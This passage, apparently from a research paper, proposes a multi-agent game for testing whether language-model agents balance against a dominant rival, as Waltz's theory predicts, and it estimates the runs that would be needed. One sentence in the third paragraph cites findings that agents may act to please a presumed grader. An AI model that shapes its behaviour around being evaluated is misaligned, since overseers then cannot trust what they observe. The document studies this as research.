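A direct test could adapt the arithmetic market. Six agents running on the same model would play in a shared world, and one, chosen at random, would start with twice the resources of any other. It would hold two-sevenths of the total, so the other five could stop it even if they wasted half their strength. In each round an agent could build up its own strength, join others against the leader, join the leader, attack another agent or do nothing. Three of the six would start with instructions to oppose whichever agent is strongest, and three with other instructions of the same length. The game should use invented names for everything, to make it harder for the model to rely on its training data.

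An experiment would need a separate version for each of the four channels. For elimination, an agent that loses everything would drop out, and a newcomer would copy the instructions of a randomly chosen survivor. For growth, no agent would drop out, but richer agents would run as more copies. For imitation, agents would see each other's results and could adopt each other's instructions. For anticipation, agents would know all the rules in advance, start without any instructions about rivals and never copy each other. If these agents balanced as well in their first round as the other populations did after fifty, foresight would be producing the balancing that Waltz attributed to selection. A control would remove agents at random, at the same rate as in the elimination version.

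The experimenter could distinguish balancing from ordinary retaliation by putting agents from each generation in fixed test cases. In some of these, the strongest agent would have been friendly and a weak one hostile. An agent that balances would move against the strongest agent, while one that retaliates would move against the hostile one. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest another check, because an agent might oppose the leader only because it thinks a grader wants it to. Training some copies to believe the opposite would show how much of the behaviour depended on that belief. The experimenter should also record whether any agent ends up with more than half of the resources, since agents that balance can still fail to stop one from dominating.

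Such a test would need many more runs than most of these experiments had. With the 20 per cent difference in death rates used earlier for six great powers, balancing should take over in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent in the control. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take about 230 runs of each version. At up to 100 rounds per run, each version would involve up to 138,000 decisions, about nine times as many as Pilgrim and colleagues collected in their whole experiment.

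Experimenters would learn most by varying how much of the benefit goes to the agent that provides it. By the earlier arithmetic, selection should spread arming easily and alliances hardly at all, unless agents often moved between worlds and those willing to contribute ended up together. If alliances spread even among agents that never moved, free-riding would be a smaller problem for Waltz's theory than the arithmetic implies.
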